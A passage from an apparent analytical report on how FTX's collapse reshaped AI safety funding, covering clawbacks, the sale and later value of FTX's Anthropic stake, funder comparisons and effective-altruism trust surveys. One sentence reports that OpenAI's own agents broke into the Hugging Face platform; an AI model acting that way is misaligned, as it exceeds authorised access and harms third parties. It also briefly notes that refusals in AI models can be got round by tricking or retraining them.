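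Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and America, settled around the end of 2023 for $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. MacAskill and Beckstead had been trustees of Effective Ventures while they worked for the Future Fund, which made the case awkward to fight because the estate could argue that the charity was close to the people giving away the money. Repaying it all also let Effective Ventures say that it had kept none of FTX's 2022 money.

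In October 2023 FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court to make the Center for AI Safety hand over records of $6.5 million it had received between May and September 2022. The Center is better known for its one-sentence statement of May 2023, in which hundreds of researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The payment period began more than 90 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy and ended less than 90 days before, so different rules could apply to the earliest and latest payments. The request for records was a step in an investigation, and does not establish that the Center did anything wrong or owed the whole sum.

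Lightcone had put some of its FTX money towards buying the Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven, its conference centre, which made the money easy to find. The hotel cost $16.5 million and the renovation about $6 million more, so FTX's share was less than a quarter. Lightcone told its donors, in a passage that Pollock quotes, that it had returned around half of what FTX gave it and spent another 15 per cent on lawyers. It therefore kept about 35 per cent, or roughly $1.7 million. Its head also spent most of his energy on the case for a year.

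The Alignment Research Center said it was returning its grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whether or not the law required repayment. Returning the money was easier for a group that had received it recently and had other donors than it would have been for a researcher who had already spent a year's salary.

In a July 2023 lawsuit against Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, the estate cited some of the foundation's projects to argue that FTX had received nothing useful for its money. They included a $300,000 grant to write a book about how to work out humans' utility function (what people value) and $400,000 for animated videos on rationalist themes. The complaint also described a memo about buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru as a refuge where effective altruists could survive a global catastrophe. The book grant will seem less odd to anyone familiar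 with AI alignment. The creditors' lawyers had every reason to choose the strangest examples, so the list is weak evidence of what a typical grant was like.

Recovering these gifts did little for customers. The four groups in the table had received about $40 million in total, less than a twentieth of the $900 million that the estate planned to pay out in July 2026 alone. FTX's stake in Anthropic brought in more than thirty times what the four groups had received.

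### The Anthropic shares

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, with an emphasis on safety. *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) relays a report that mutual acquaintances introduced Amodei to Bankman-Fried, who shared his worries about powerful AI. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first funding round. In late 2021 Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through Alameda for about 13.5 per cent of the company.

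Ellison, Singh, Tallinn and Macroscopic (then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research) invested in the same round. If Macroscopic kept its shares, some of its present wealth comes from AI, so counting all its grants as cryptocurrency money overstates cryptocurrency's contribution.

Alameda still owned its Anthropic shares, so the estate didn't have to claw them back. It sold them in two batches in 2024. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese account of the deal, reports that 44.54 million shares sold for about $1.336 billion, which works out at $30 a share. Grigera Naón attributes the whole purchase to Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had once worked, although she also names other buyers. Court papers for the first sale, which raised $884 million, list about two dozen buyers, including Jane Street, which paid roughly $100 million. The largest buyer, a company linked to the Abu Dhabi state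 investment fund Mubadala, paid $500 million, and the Ford Foundation bought a small amount. The venture firm G Squared led the purchase of the remaining shares that summer.

The sale returned 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) gives a closing price of $97.17 that day and values FTX's former stake at $43.28 billion. Basis Desk uses AI to write its articles, so its figure needs checking. Multiplying Huxiu's share count by $97.17 gives $4.3 billion, exactly a tenth of the published value. The two figures would match if Anthropic split each old share into ten before the listing, as companies often do to lower the price of a single share.

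| | Price per share, after the split | Value of FTX's shares | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda buys, 2021 | $1.12 | $500M | about 13.5% |
| Estate sells, 2024 | $3.00 | $1.34B | 7.84% |
| Top of the proposed price range, November 2026 | $78 | $34.7B | about 2.5% |
| First day's close, 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | $43.3B | about 2.5% |

The percentages shrink because of dilution. When a company raises money, it usually issues new shares, so each existing share becomes a smaller part of the company. An investor with 13 of a company's 100 shares owns 13 per cent of it, but if the company issues 420 more shares, she owns only 2.5 per cent. She may still be far richer if each share is now worth more.

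Ignoring dilution produces very large errors. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) applied the 7.84 per cent stake that the estate held by 2024 to a possible company valuation of $1.5 trillion, though it noted that this ignored later dilution. At about 2.5 per cent, the same valuation gives $37 billion. The safest method is to multiply the number of shares by the share price, since the number of shares held doesn't change when others buy in.

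Even $43.3 billion is a paper value. Early investors usually can't sell until some months after a listing, and a holder of 445 million shares would probably push the price down by selling quickly. If the average sale price were 20 per cent below the first day's close, the stake would have fetched $34.6 billion.

It is also hard to blame the estate for selling. Its job was to pay customers who had already waited more than a year, and it should not have gambled their money on a young company that might have failed. Bankman-Fried has complained about the sale from prison, but the case for holding the shares relies on hindsight. He had bought them while customers believed their money was safe at FTX. Any gain would have gone first to creditors, so AI safety did not lose the difference between $1.3 billion and $43 billion.

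### What the grantees knew

None of these records shows whether the people who took FTX's money had reason to suspect where it came from. The criminal trial concerned what Bankman-Fried told customers, lenders and investors, so prosecutors did not need to ask about grantees. The question is also mostly unnecessary under the clawback rules, because a charity that gave FTX nothing in return can lose a constructive fraud case without anyone examining what it knew. If the charity settles, the case ends before a judge decides whether it acted in good faith.

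The trial offers some indirect evidence about who knew how FTX used customers' deposits. Singh, a donor to the foundation and one of the most senior people at FTX, told the jury that he had wanted to resign once he realised he was taking part in a crime. If some of FTX's own lawyers and engineers didn't know about the deposits, a researcher who applied through a website is very unlikely to have known. The inference is weaker for people in Bankman-Fried's social circle. Those who left Alameda in 2018 had seen him take risks and keep poor records, and some had warned leading effective altruists about him. But knowing that he was careless with money is far from knowing that he was taking customers' deposits, which by most accounts happened later.

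In the comments under the Future Fund's launch post, an administrator at the University of California, Santa Cruz asked for the foundation's charitable documents and proof that it legally existed. Someone at Berkeley had also asked about its status in the Bahamas. Another reader later noticed that the Santa Cruz administrator had posted twice, months apart, and concluded that nobody had answered. The requests suggest that the fund was giving away millions of dollars before it had its basic documents ready to send. They are not a sign that anyone suspected fraud, because universities ask every new donor for this paperwork.

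Amodei, who sold Bankman-Fried a large part of Anthropic, has said he saw enough warning signs to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board. He said this after the collapse, when it reflected well on him, so it is much weaker evidence that a careful person could have noticed something than emails and board minutes from 2021 and 2022 would be. Few of those are public.

Nobody can use the records to trace an individual grant to an individual customer either. FTX earned real money from trading fees, and Alameda mixed its own funds with customers' deposits. If an account holds $60 million of profits and $40 million of deposits, nobody can say which dollars paid for a $10 million grant. One convention courts use is to treat the account holder as spending his own money first, so the whole grant would count as profits. Another is to divide each payment in proportion to the money in the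 account, so $4 million of the grant would count as customers' money. The choice of convention can decide who gets paid, but it isn't evidence of what the person who received the grant had been told.

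## Comparing grants before and after: priorities and resilience

Court records show which AI safety groups FTX paid, but not what those groups would have done without the money. Comparing FTX with other funders gives a better indication. The most useful comparison is with Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, because most of its money comes from a fortune made at Facebook rather than in cryptocurrency. If cryptocurrency donors steered the field toward their own priorities, their grants should look different from Coefficient's.

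The funders were connected, though. Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the FTX Future Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, and Jaan Tallinn both provided initial funding for Lightcone Commons, a grant scheme announced in 2026 that uses the S-process of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Where their portfolios look alike, it may be because they took advice from the same people.

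### Ideas that came before the money

The field's main ideas are older than its cryptocurrency donors. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace them to MIRI and to Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. MIRI was founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and turned to its dangers in 2005. Both groups thought that giving such a system human values would be extremely hard and that AI might improve very suddenly. Researchers and policymakers still use much of their vocabulary. MIRI's lead early donor was Peter Thiel, who had made his money from PayPal.

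Jed McCaleb's gift of XRP reached MIRI in about 2014, the year Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a general audience. The larger gifts of ether came three years later. Cryptocurrency money therefore can't be why the field first worried about superintelligence, but it could have determined which of the many possible responses got staff and offices.

### Five sets of grants

| Funder | Main source of money | AI's share of its giving | Average grant | What stands out in its AI giving |
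|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | FTX | about 15% by June 2022 | $500,000 | People and new groups found by regrantors |
| Future of Life Institute | Buterin's Shiba Inu coins | no figure | no figure | Policy, public campaigns, doctoral fellowships |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Tallinn's mixed fortune | 86% in 2025 | $390,000 | Legal limits on AI |
| Macroscopic | Apparently FTX's token, FTT | no figure | no figure | Cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare |
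| Coefficient Giving | Facebook | 12% in its early years, about 40% in 2025 | $1.8M | Established research and policy groups |

The Future Fund gave a smaller share of its money to AI safety than its reputation suggests. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that by June 2022 the fund had given about $20 million to AI safety projects, out of about $132 million in grants and investments for all causes. Much of the rest went to work on pandemics and on effective altruism itself.

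Coefficient made the biggest move towards AI of any funder in the table. By the overview's count, Open Philanthropy had given AI safety $336 million out of $2.8 billion, or 12 per cent. In 2025, Manifund counts roughly $400 million out of about $1 billion, or 40 per cent. Manifund's figure includes a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks, but that difference in definition can't explain the whole rise. Coefficient made this shift with Moskovitz's money, without any help from tokens.

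SFF's funding also shifted toward AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that earlier rounds gave more to work on nuclear war, general disaster resilience and other policy, and attributes the change to advances in AI. It adds that many past grantees had switched to AI within a year or two. Renewing the same grants would therefore have moved much of SFF's funding to AI.

The recipients overlapped too. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center received money from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, and SFF funded the Center's model-testing team. Open Philanthropy and SFF both funded Redwood Research, which studies how to keep an untrustworthy AI under control. Open Philanthropy and FTX both funded the Center for AI Safety. In mainstream technical research, cryptocurrency donors mostly gave additional money to groups that already had other funding.

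The best evidence that cryptocurrency money changed priorities comes from Macroscopic, which concentrates on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. It is the only large funder in Manifund's bulletin to name cooperation as a priority. In 2021 it committed $15 million to set up the Cooperative AI Foundation, which pays academics to study how AI systems might bargain, threaten or keep agreements. People in Macroscopic's circle had been writing about conflict between powerful AIs for years before FTX opened, so here too the interest came before the money. Without the money, though, there would probably have been only a few papers on the subject and no foundation.

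The Future Fund contributed mostly through its regranting scheme. Its average grant was close to SFF's, but some of the money went to individuals, while Open Philanthropy's typical grants went to organisations. According to the overview, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $257,000, compared with $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that supports individuals and new projects. When FTX failed, the field lost a generous backer of people at the start of their careers, which helps explain who suffered afterwards.

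### Buterin's complaint

Public advocacy is the other area where cryptocurrency money stands out, but Buterin, the donor, dislikes the result. When he gave the Future of Life Institute his Shiba Inu coins in 2021, it had shown him a plan that covered every major existential risk, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. In a post on X on 13 March 2026, he wrote that it had since turned to "cultural and political action as a primary method".

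Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes Buterin's main worry, that coordinated political action backed by large pools of money can solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends it. His example was the Institute's approach to biosafety, which he described as building safeguards into AI models and DNA-making machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. People can get around such refusals by tricking or retraining a model. He feared that supporters of the approach would respond by trying to ban open-source AI, and would then back one well-meaning company to dominate the world, making everybody else their enemy.

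CoinDesk's *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest* (2026) adds another of his objections, which I think is the strongest. When governments restrict a dangerous technology, they usually exempt their own security agencies, which may be running some of the most dangerous programmes.

According to the same article, Buterin understood that the Institute changed because it believed human-level AI was coming quickly and somebody had to stand up to the big AI companies' lobbying budgets. He had raised his concerns privately several times before publishing them. The Institute did not immediately respond to CoinDesk's request for comment.

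His account of the change fits what the Institute did in public. Its 2022 grants still covered subjects from nuclear war to conservation. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, it published the open letter that made it famous, which asked AI laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months.

The accounts support him less clearly. The Future of Life Institute spent a little under $2 million on media and outreach in 2024, 11 per cent of its $17 million total. In 2025 it spent three times as much, $5.8 million, but its whole budget had grown so quickly that the share rose only to 12.5 per cent. Grants to other charities took 58 per cent. The accounts have no separate line for advocacy, and some of the grants and professional fees surely paid for it, so 12.5 per cent is a minimum for advocacy's share.

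The prediction about one dominant company is harder to reconcile with the Institute's refusal to take money from any AI company. Its finances page names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Buterin was describing where he thinks the reasoning behind restriction leads, and he made the same argument against Scott Alexander's Plan C in November.

The value of biosafety restrictions depends largely on whether other defences back them up. If 100 people a year tried to order a dangerous DNA sequence and screening stopped 90, the remaining ten could still start a pandemic, which is Buterin's point. But clean air and fast vaccines, the kind of defence he favours under d/acc, would protect people better against ten attempts than against 100. A funder could accept his objection to "putting all your eggs" in restriction and still pay for screening.

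He also supports some political campaigning. He praised the Institute's "pro-human AI declaration", an example of political and cultural action, because it united conservatives with progressives and Americans with Europeans and Chinese. He wants campaigns that keep power spread out, so the dispute is mostly about which policies the money promotes.

### What an unconditional gift leaves to the donor

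The Institute calls Buterin's contribution unconditional and says the resulting endowment guarantees its independence. The endowment does make the Institute independent of everyone, including Buterin, who can't threaten to stop paying because the Institute already has the money.

He could choose the recipient and when to give. After that, he could influence the recipient only through his reputation, as he tried to do in March 2026. Tallinn has also given to the Institute, but he votes on its policies as one of its five directors. SFF's recommenders decide again every year whether a group deserves further funding.

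The coins sold for 20 to 50 times what Buterin had expected. A donor might reasonably give $20 million on the basis of a plan and an informal agreement, but want a written agreement for $500 million. Buterin had settled the terms of the gift before its size was determined by the memecoin market.

Conditions would have had a drawback, because they hold a recipient to the donor's view on the day of the gift, and that view can go out of date. If Buterin had required the Institute to split its spending equally between AI, biology and nuclear weapons, it would have had to keep that split after ChatGPT's release, when many people inside and outside the field thought AI had become far more urgent.

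MIRI's anonymous donor compromised in 2021 by capping how much of the gift MIRI could spend each year. A cap gives neither side control over the work, but it slows any change of direction. Buterin could also have paid in yearly instalments, but this would have been a bad idea with Shiba Inu because the price might have collapsed before the second payment.

### What the field lost in November 2022

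The Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022. The overview excludes later payments because they were exposed to clawbacks. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. If the Future Fund had lasted, it might well have become the field's largest donor.

Most of the loss people felt was of money they had expected but never received. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put funding across all the causes the movement supports at several hundred million dollars a year less than people had expected a year earlier. Groups had hired staff, rented offices and advised students to change careers because of those expectations.

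| Year | AI safety spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9M | Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate for the field |
| 2022 | $32M | Future Fund alone, February to August |
| 2023 | about $80M | Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $111M | Nine sources, including government and company grants |
| 2025 | about $554M | Manifund's list of funders, with Coefficient at $400M rather than $409M |

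The yearly totals are not directly comparable. Some of the fivefold jump in 2025 comes from Manifund's broader definition, and multi-year grants distort single years. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives the example of an $11 million grant to a Berkeley centre, which counts entirely towards 2021 although it was meant to last five years. Even so, the totals show no sign of a lasting slump after FTX's collapse.

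Help came quickly but in small amounts. Within days, the nonprofit Nonlinear offered bridging grants of up to $10,000 to people who had been relying on the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding, but paused most of its other new commitments in the same areas until it understood how much money remained. Tallinn was the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a new rapid grant program with $5 million for its first round.

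Ten months after the collapse, small projects still faced funding gaps. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short by $450,000 a month, and its sister fund for effective altruist projects by $550,000. At the median grant of $25,000, the Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall meant turning away about 18 people or projects a month. Over six months, the two shortfalls totaled $6 million, which was small compared with the new money arriving elsewhere.

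Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, is the best-documented case of a group that shrank. Pollock quotes its account of going from $8 million a year to $3 million. Of its three large funders, FTX went bankrupt, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation stopped accepting Open Philanthropy's recommendations for anything involved in building the rationalist community, and only SFF remained. In 2023, Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each, Alexander gave $100,000 and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000, which together covered more than two-thirds of a year at the reduced budget. Buterin's and McCaleb's cryptocurrency money therefore did a good deal to rescue a group that the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had damaged.

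Pollock guesses that the foundation's withdrawal was also fallout from FTX. It may have been, since Lightcone blamed concern for Moskovitz's reputation, but the foundation said publicly that it had taken on too much.

An organization that closed after FTX's collapse in November 2022 didn't necessarily close because of it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford shut in April 2024, but its trouble was with the university, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money since 2020.

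### ChatGPT, nineteen days later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Public interest in AI jumped, and new funders followed. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. In October a group of companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced $10 million for testing models, and in December OpenAI added $10 million in research grants. America's National Science Foundation also began a $20 million programme, with a quarter of the money coming from Open Philanthropy.

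This makes it very hard to measure the effect of FTX's collapse. Suppose AI safety spending was $100 million before and $110 million afterwards. The collapse might have removed $10 million while ChatGPT brought in $20 million, or it might have removed $60 million while ChatGPT brought in $70 million. The total is the same in both cases, but the collapse did far more damage in the second.

A better test would compare groups within the field, since ChatGPT raised interest in all of them. A researcher could list the AI safety groups that received FTX money in 2022, find similar groups that received none, and see how many of each were still working two years later. If 70 per cent of the first and 90 per cent of the second survived, the 20-point gap would be a rough estimate of the damage. That estimate would be too high if the Future Fund had chosen riskier projects, as it said it wanted to,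 because those would have failed more often anyway.

The available evidence points to damage in one part of the field and growth in another. The companies' joint fund paid for evaluations and for attempts to make models misbehave. OpenAI's grants went to questions such as how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. In the 2024 tally, the science foundation and the two company schemes gave $22.9 million, about a fifth of the total. But few of the people a Future Fund regrantor might have backed, such as a graduate who wanted six months to learn the field, could apply for this money. Open Philanthropy could have filled more of the gap, but in 2023 its AI safety teams had too few staff to assess grants.

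### Counting the funders

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. If three funders give 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the money, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. The index is 1 for a single funder and 0.1 for ten equal-sized ones. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same result. American competition authorities treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

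| Figures | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 tally | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Manifund, 2025 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Manifund, expected for 2026 | just under 0.4 | about 2.6 |
| Weiss-Blatt's five totals | 0.53 | 1.9 |

By any of these measures, AI safety depends on two or three funders. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports the view of Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, but most AI safety funding doesn't yet reflect that lesson. The lower score for 2026 rests on forecasts, chiefly that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million after giving nothing in 2025 and that the donor adviser Longview will at least triple its total. Different versions of Manifund's bulletin put Longview's 2026 giving at $200 million and $350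 million.

The tax returns showed that Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map counts money the Future of Life Institute moved between related charities as if the Institute had spent the money. Replacing her $486.2 million with the roughly $130 million that has gone to outside groups or the Institute's own work raises her index to about 0.65. Counting a slowly paid-out endowment in full makes the field look more diverse than it is in any given year.

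The index also doesn't account for the chance that a funder will stop giving. If the Future Fund had survived and given $64 million in 2024, as much as Open Philanthropy did, the index for that year would have dropped from 0.36 to 0.28. AI safety funding would have looked more secure, even though the second large funder's money was customers' deposits.

### From token prices to AI shares

Cryptocurrency had become a fairly small part of the field's income by 2025, when crypto-derived and mixed fortunes together supplied about 16 per cent of the year's grants. The new money now expected depends instead on the share prices of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if both Anthropic and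 OpenAI list their shares.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026) calculates the value of the company's charitable promises in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. An estimate at $95 a share put the company's new Public Benefit Fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts at $156 billion. At the third day's closing price of $87.64, the same shares were worth $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the total by about $1.6 billion. Between the first trade, at $111.50, and that close, the paper value of the promises fell by about $39 billion, or about 70 times what Manifund's funders gave AI safety in 2025.

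It is not known how much of this will reach AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff are close to effective altruism, which favours AI safety as well as global health. If 1 per cent of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.4 billion, two and a half times the 2025 total. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) describes the movement as still recovering from FTX while it waits for a far larger sum.

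The promises vary in strength. Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the Public Benefit Fund, but the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and it has no timetable for paying out. Employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and many will use donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for making grants. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their personal stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. A charity that hired staff in 2026 counting on this pledge would be repeating the mistake some of FTX's grantees made, though nobody suggests that Anthropic's money belongs to anyone else.

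Anthropic's shares are a sounder asset than FTT was. The company has paying customers and must publish audited accounts, while FTT drew its value from the exchange that issued it and lost almost all of it in a few days. An AI company's shares could still halve in a bad year, as shares in many successful technology companies have done.

Several of the existing funders already have wealth tied to AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Macroscopic bought Anthropic shares in 2021, and Tallinn led the company's first funding round. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its holding in OpenAI. Those four sources account for about $1.4 billion of the $1.7 billion that the largest funders expect to give in 2026, although most of Coefficient's share still comes from Facebook.

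Depending on AI shares has one advantage over depending on ether. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise as safety work becomes more urgent, and if AI disappoints, the field will need less money. This hedge fails when shares fall because something has gone wrong. For example, a serious accident or a law halting the training of new models could cut the field's income when it needs money most.

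Wealth held in AI shares also creates a conflict of interest that token wealth didn't. The price of ether hardly depended on whether governments restricted AI. But if a foundation with $10 billion of AI shares funds a campaign to pause AI, and the campaign lowers the share price by 30 per cent, the foundation loses $3 billion of its endowment. Even honest trustees may find reasons to fund something else. Moving the shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, removes the personal gain but doesn't solve this problem.

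Stan goes further, calling independent scrutiny of AI a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought Redwood in after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The example shows dependence on Coefficient more than on AI shares, since Coefficient had plenty of money before either listing. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a closer example, SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. Campos, who wrote about the field's closeness to its donors, founded SaferAI. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI has downgraded its ratings three times, which suggests that it isn't simply favouring its backers, but it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest.

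Selling the shares is the obvious remedy. The Future of Life Institute sold its coins within about a year and a half. Anthropic's founders mostly have to wait up to a year before they can sell their shares.

Shorb expects medium-sized donors to matter more, and many of them could be Anthropic employees. If 500 employees each gave AI safety $2 million a year, the extra $1 billion would cut the Herfindahl index for 2026 from just under 0.4 to about 0.15, below the competition authorities' threshold. But all 500 would still hold the same company's stock, so one bad quarter at Anthropic could reduce all their gifts at once.

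## Surveys and interviews: what FTX did to trust

Grants to AI safety recovered quickly after 2022, but this does not show that members of the field still trusted its leaders. Most of the evidence on trust comes from the effective altruism movement, which regularly surveys its members. The results are only a rough guide to AI safety, since many AI safety researchers never belonged to the movement.

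### What members thought in December 2022

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, runs the EA Survey. The 2022 survey was already open when FTX went bankrupt, and in December Rethink Priorities added questions about the collapse. It did this with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations the questions were about. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people. Of these, 1,012 came from the 3,567 who completed the main survey, and the other 300 filled in a separate form.

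Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community, on a scale of 1 to 10, about half a point lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. The crisis had given 58 per cent of them concerns about the movement's central organisations, 48 per cent about those organisations' leaders, and only 25 per cent about the movement's principles. Most still trusted the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, but 31 per cent had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. That question didn't cover trust in employees of FTX and Alameda, so the answers don't simply reflect anger at Bankman-Fried.

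Members disagreed about whether half a point was a lot. West (2023), then a senior manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, concluded in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* that the collapse hadn't changed feelings about the movement very much overall. One reader replied that such satisfaction scores rarely fall outside 7 to 9.5, because unhappy people leave and stop answering surveys, so half a point is a large part of the range people use.

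Jamie Elsey of Rethink Priorities then looked at the 951 people who had given both ratings. Satisfaction fell for 43 per cent of them, stayed the same for 53 per cent and rose for 4 per cent. Two-thirds of those who were less satisfied dropped by a single point. Although the average drop was half a point, about one respondent in seven dropped by two points or more.

People who prioritised longtermist causes, which aim to protect humanity's long-run future and include AI risk, were less worried on every question about concerns than those who favoured global poverty or mental health. They also tended to trust the central organisations more. The part of the movement closest to AI safety therefore seems to have kept more of its confidence, even though the Future Fund was meant to fund its causes. The most engaged members were more concerned than others about the organisations and their leaders,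 so the loss of trust wasn't limited to people on the fringes.

Some members thought the loss of trust was partly healthy. A commenter on West's post didn't want to go back to trust that had "bordered on hero worship". Others complained that the leaders had gone quiet for months and given legal reasons for their silence.

### Did the drop last?

| Survey | Respondents | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
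|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no figure | 7.26 |
| 2022, whole survey | 3,567 | 7.16 |
| 2022, answers after the collapse | no figure | 6.95 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 398 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | about 2,000 | 7.11 |

The scores seem to have kept falling for a year and then recovered, though some of that change may reflect who answered. The low point comes from a much smaller survey. Some of its respondents came through a post on the movement's online forum that also advertised a survey about harassment, and they were less satisfied than those who came through an email to previous respondents.

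Newcomers could also account for some of the recovery. In the 2024 survey, people who had joined that year gave an average of 7.55, while those who had joined before 2010 gave 6.25. Suppose four-fifths of respondents were still at 7.0, close to the level just after the collapse, and the other fifth averaged 7.55 like the newcomers. The overall average would then be 7.11, the actual figure for 2024, without anyone who had lived through the collapse feeling any better.

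Memory is also unreliable. The half-point drop in December 2022 depended on what respondents remembered feeling a few weeks earlier. A year later, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* compared what some of the same people had reported after the collapse with what they now remembered. They had given an average of 7.4 at the time but remembered 6.9. The researchers suggested that they might have been thinking of early 2023, when more damaging details had come out. People may also remember a scandal as having upset them more than it did. A comparison within the 2022 survey doesn't rely on memory. People who answered after the collapse gave lower scores than those who answered before it, and this was true of both highly engaged and less engaged members.

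By the end of 2023, FTX was one of many complaints. Of the 304 people who explained why they were dissatisfied, 13 per cent (about 40 people) called FTX a very important reason, while 16 per cent objected to the movement's heavy focus on AI, existential risk and the long-term future. Trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy was a little lower than a year earlier, and 46 per cent wanted the community to change more than it had.

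The scandal had a clearer effect on what members called themselves. In December 2022, 38 per cent said they were less likely to associate publicly with effective altruism. A year later, 31 per cent had stopped using the name but still promoted the movement's ideas or projects, and only 6 per cent had permanently stopped promoting them.

*EA Survey 2022* reports that 84 per cent of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in effective altruism in three years, and in 2024 the figure was 86 per cent. These percentages are bound to be too high, because people who had already left were unlikely to answer.

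### Pledges, donors and conferences

*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, October 2023) collected public participation figures, which don't rely on what people say about themselves, from the movement's own dashboards.

| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can: new pledges | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| EA Newsletter: subscribers per month | 289 gained | 153 lost |
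| EA Funds: rise in donors from November to December | 36% on average | 6% in 2022 |
| EA Funds: donations, January to September | 2022 total | 23% lower in 2023 |
| Google: clearly negative searches among the 19 most related to the movement | 1 in early 2022 | 8 in summer 2023 |

Members of Giving What We Can pledge to give a share of their income to charity, usually at least 10 per cent. Its head, Luke Freeman, agreed that FTX had done more damage than many people in the movement realised, but thought the comparison exaggerated the damage. Pledges had jumped in 2022 while William MacAskill was promoting his book *What We Owe the Future*, so some decline was likely anyway. Falling markets had also made large donors less generous.

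Freeman added that the board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity, had told Giving What We Can to pause its Christmas giving campaigns as part of the legal response to the collapse. The pause may explain some of the missing pledges. Even so, daily pledges fell sharply in mid-November, when FTX failed. Members and well-known supporters had also become less willing to recommend the pledge to others.

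The newsletter and the movement's introductory web page both did worse in 2023, but they aren't separate evidence, because much of the newsletter's growth came from people who signed up on that page. Fewer visits would mean fewer new subscribers. 80,000 Hours had a milder decline. Its website traffic, podcast listening and applications for careers advice dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered by the third quarter. An employee thought lower interest in effective altruism was probably one cause, but the charity had also cut its marketing in late 2022.

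ChatGPT makes the participation figures even harder to interpret. Public interest in AI risk grew sharply in 2023, so a movement that had warned about it for years should have gained members. A commenter on the October analysis compared the movement to a company whose shares stay flat while the rest of its industry rises by 35 per cent. On this view, FTX could have done serious damage even if participation stayed flat. The damage can't be calculated from these numbers because nobody knows how much the movement would have grown without FTX.

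The decline in participation lasted about two years. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* reports that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, after moderate falls in 2023 and 2024. The target was 7.5 to 10 per cent, according to its chief executive in *Building sustainable momentum*. EA Global London drew 1,596 people in 2025, 12 per cent more than in 2024 and the most at any of the Centre's main conferences, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*. These are the Centre's own figures, and the growth could be due as much to excitement about AI as to forgiveness for FTX.

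### Who had heard of effective altruism?

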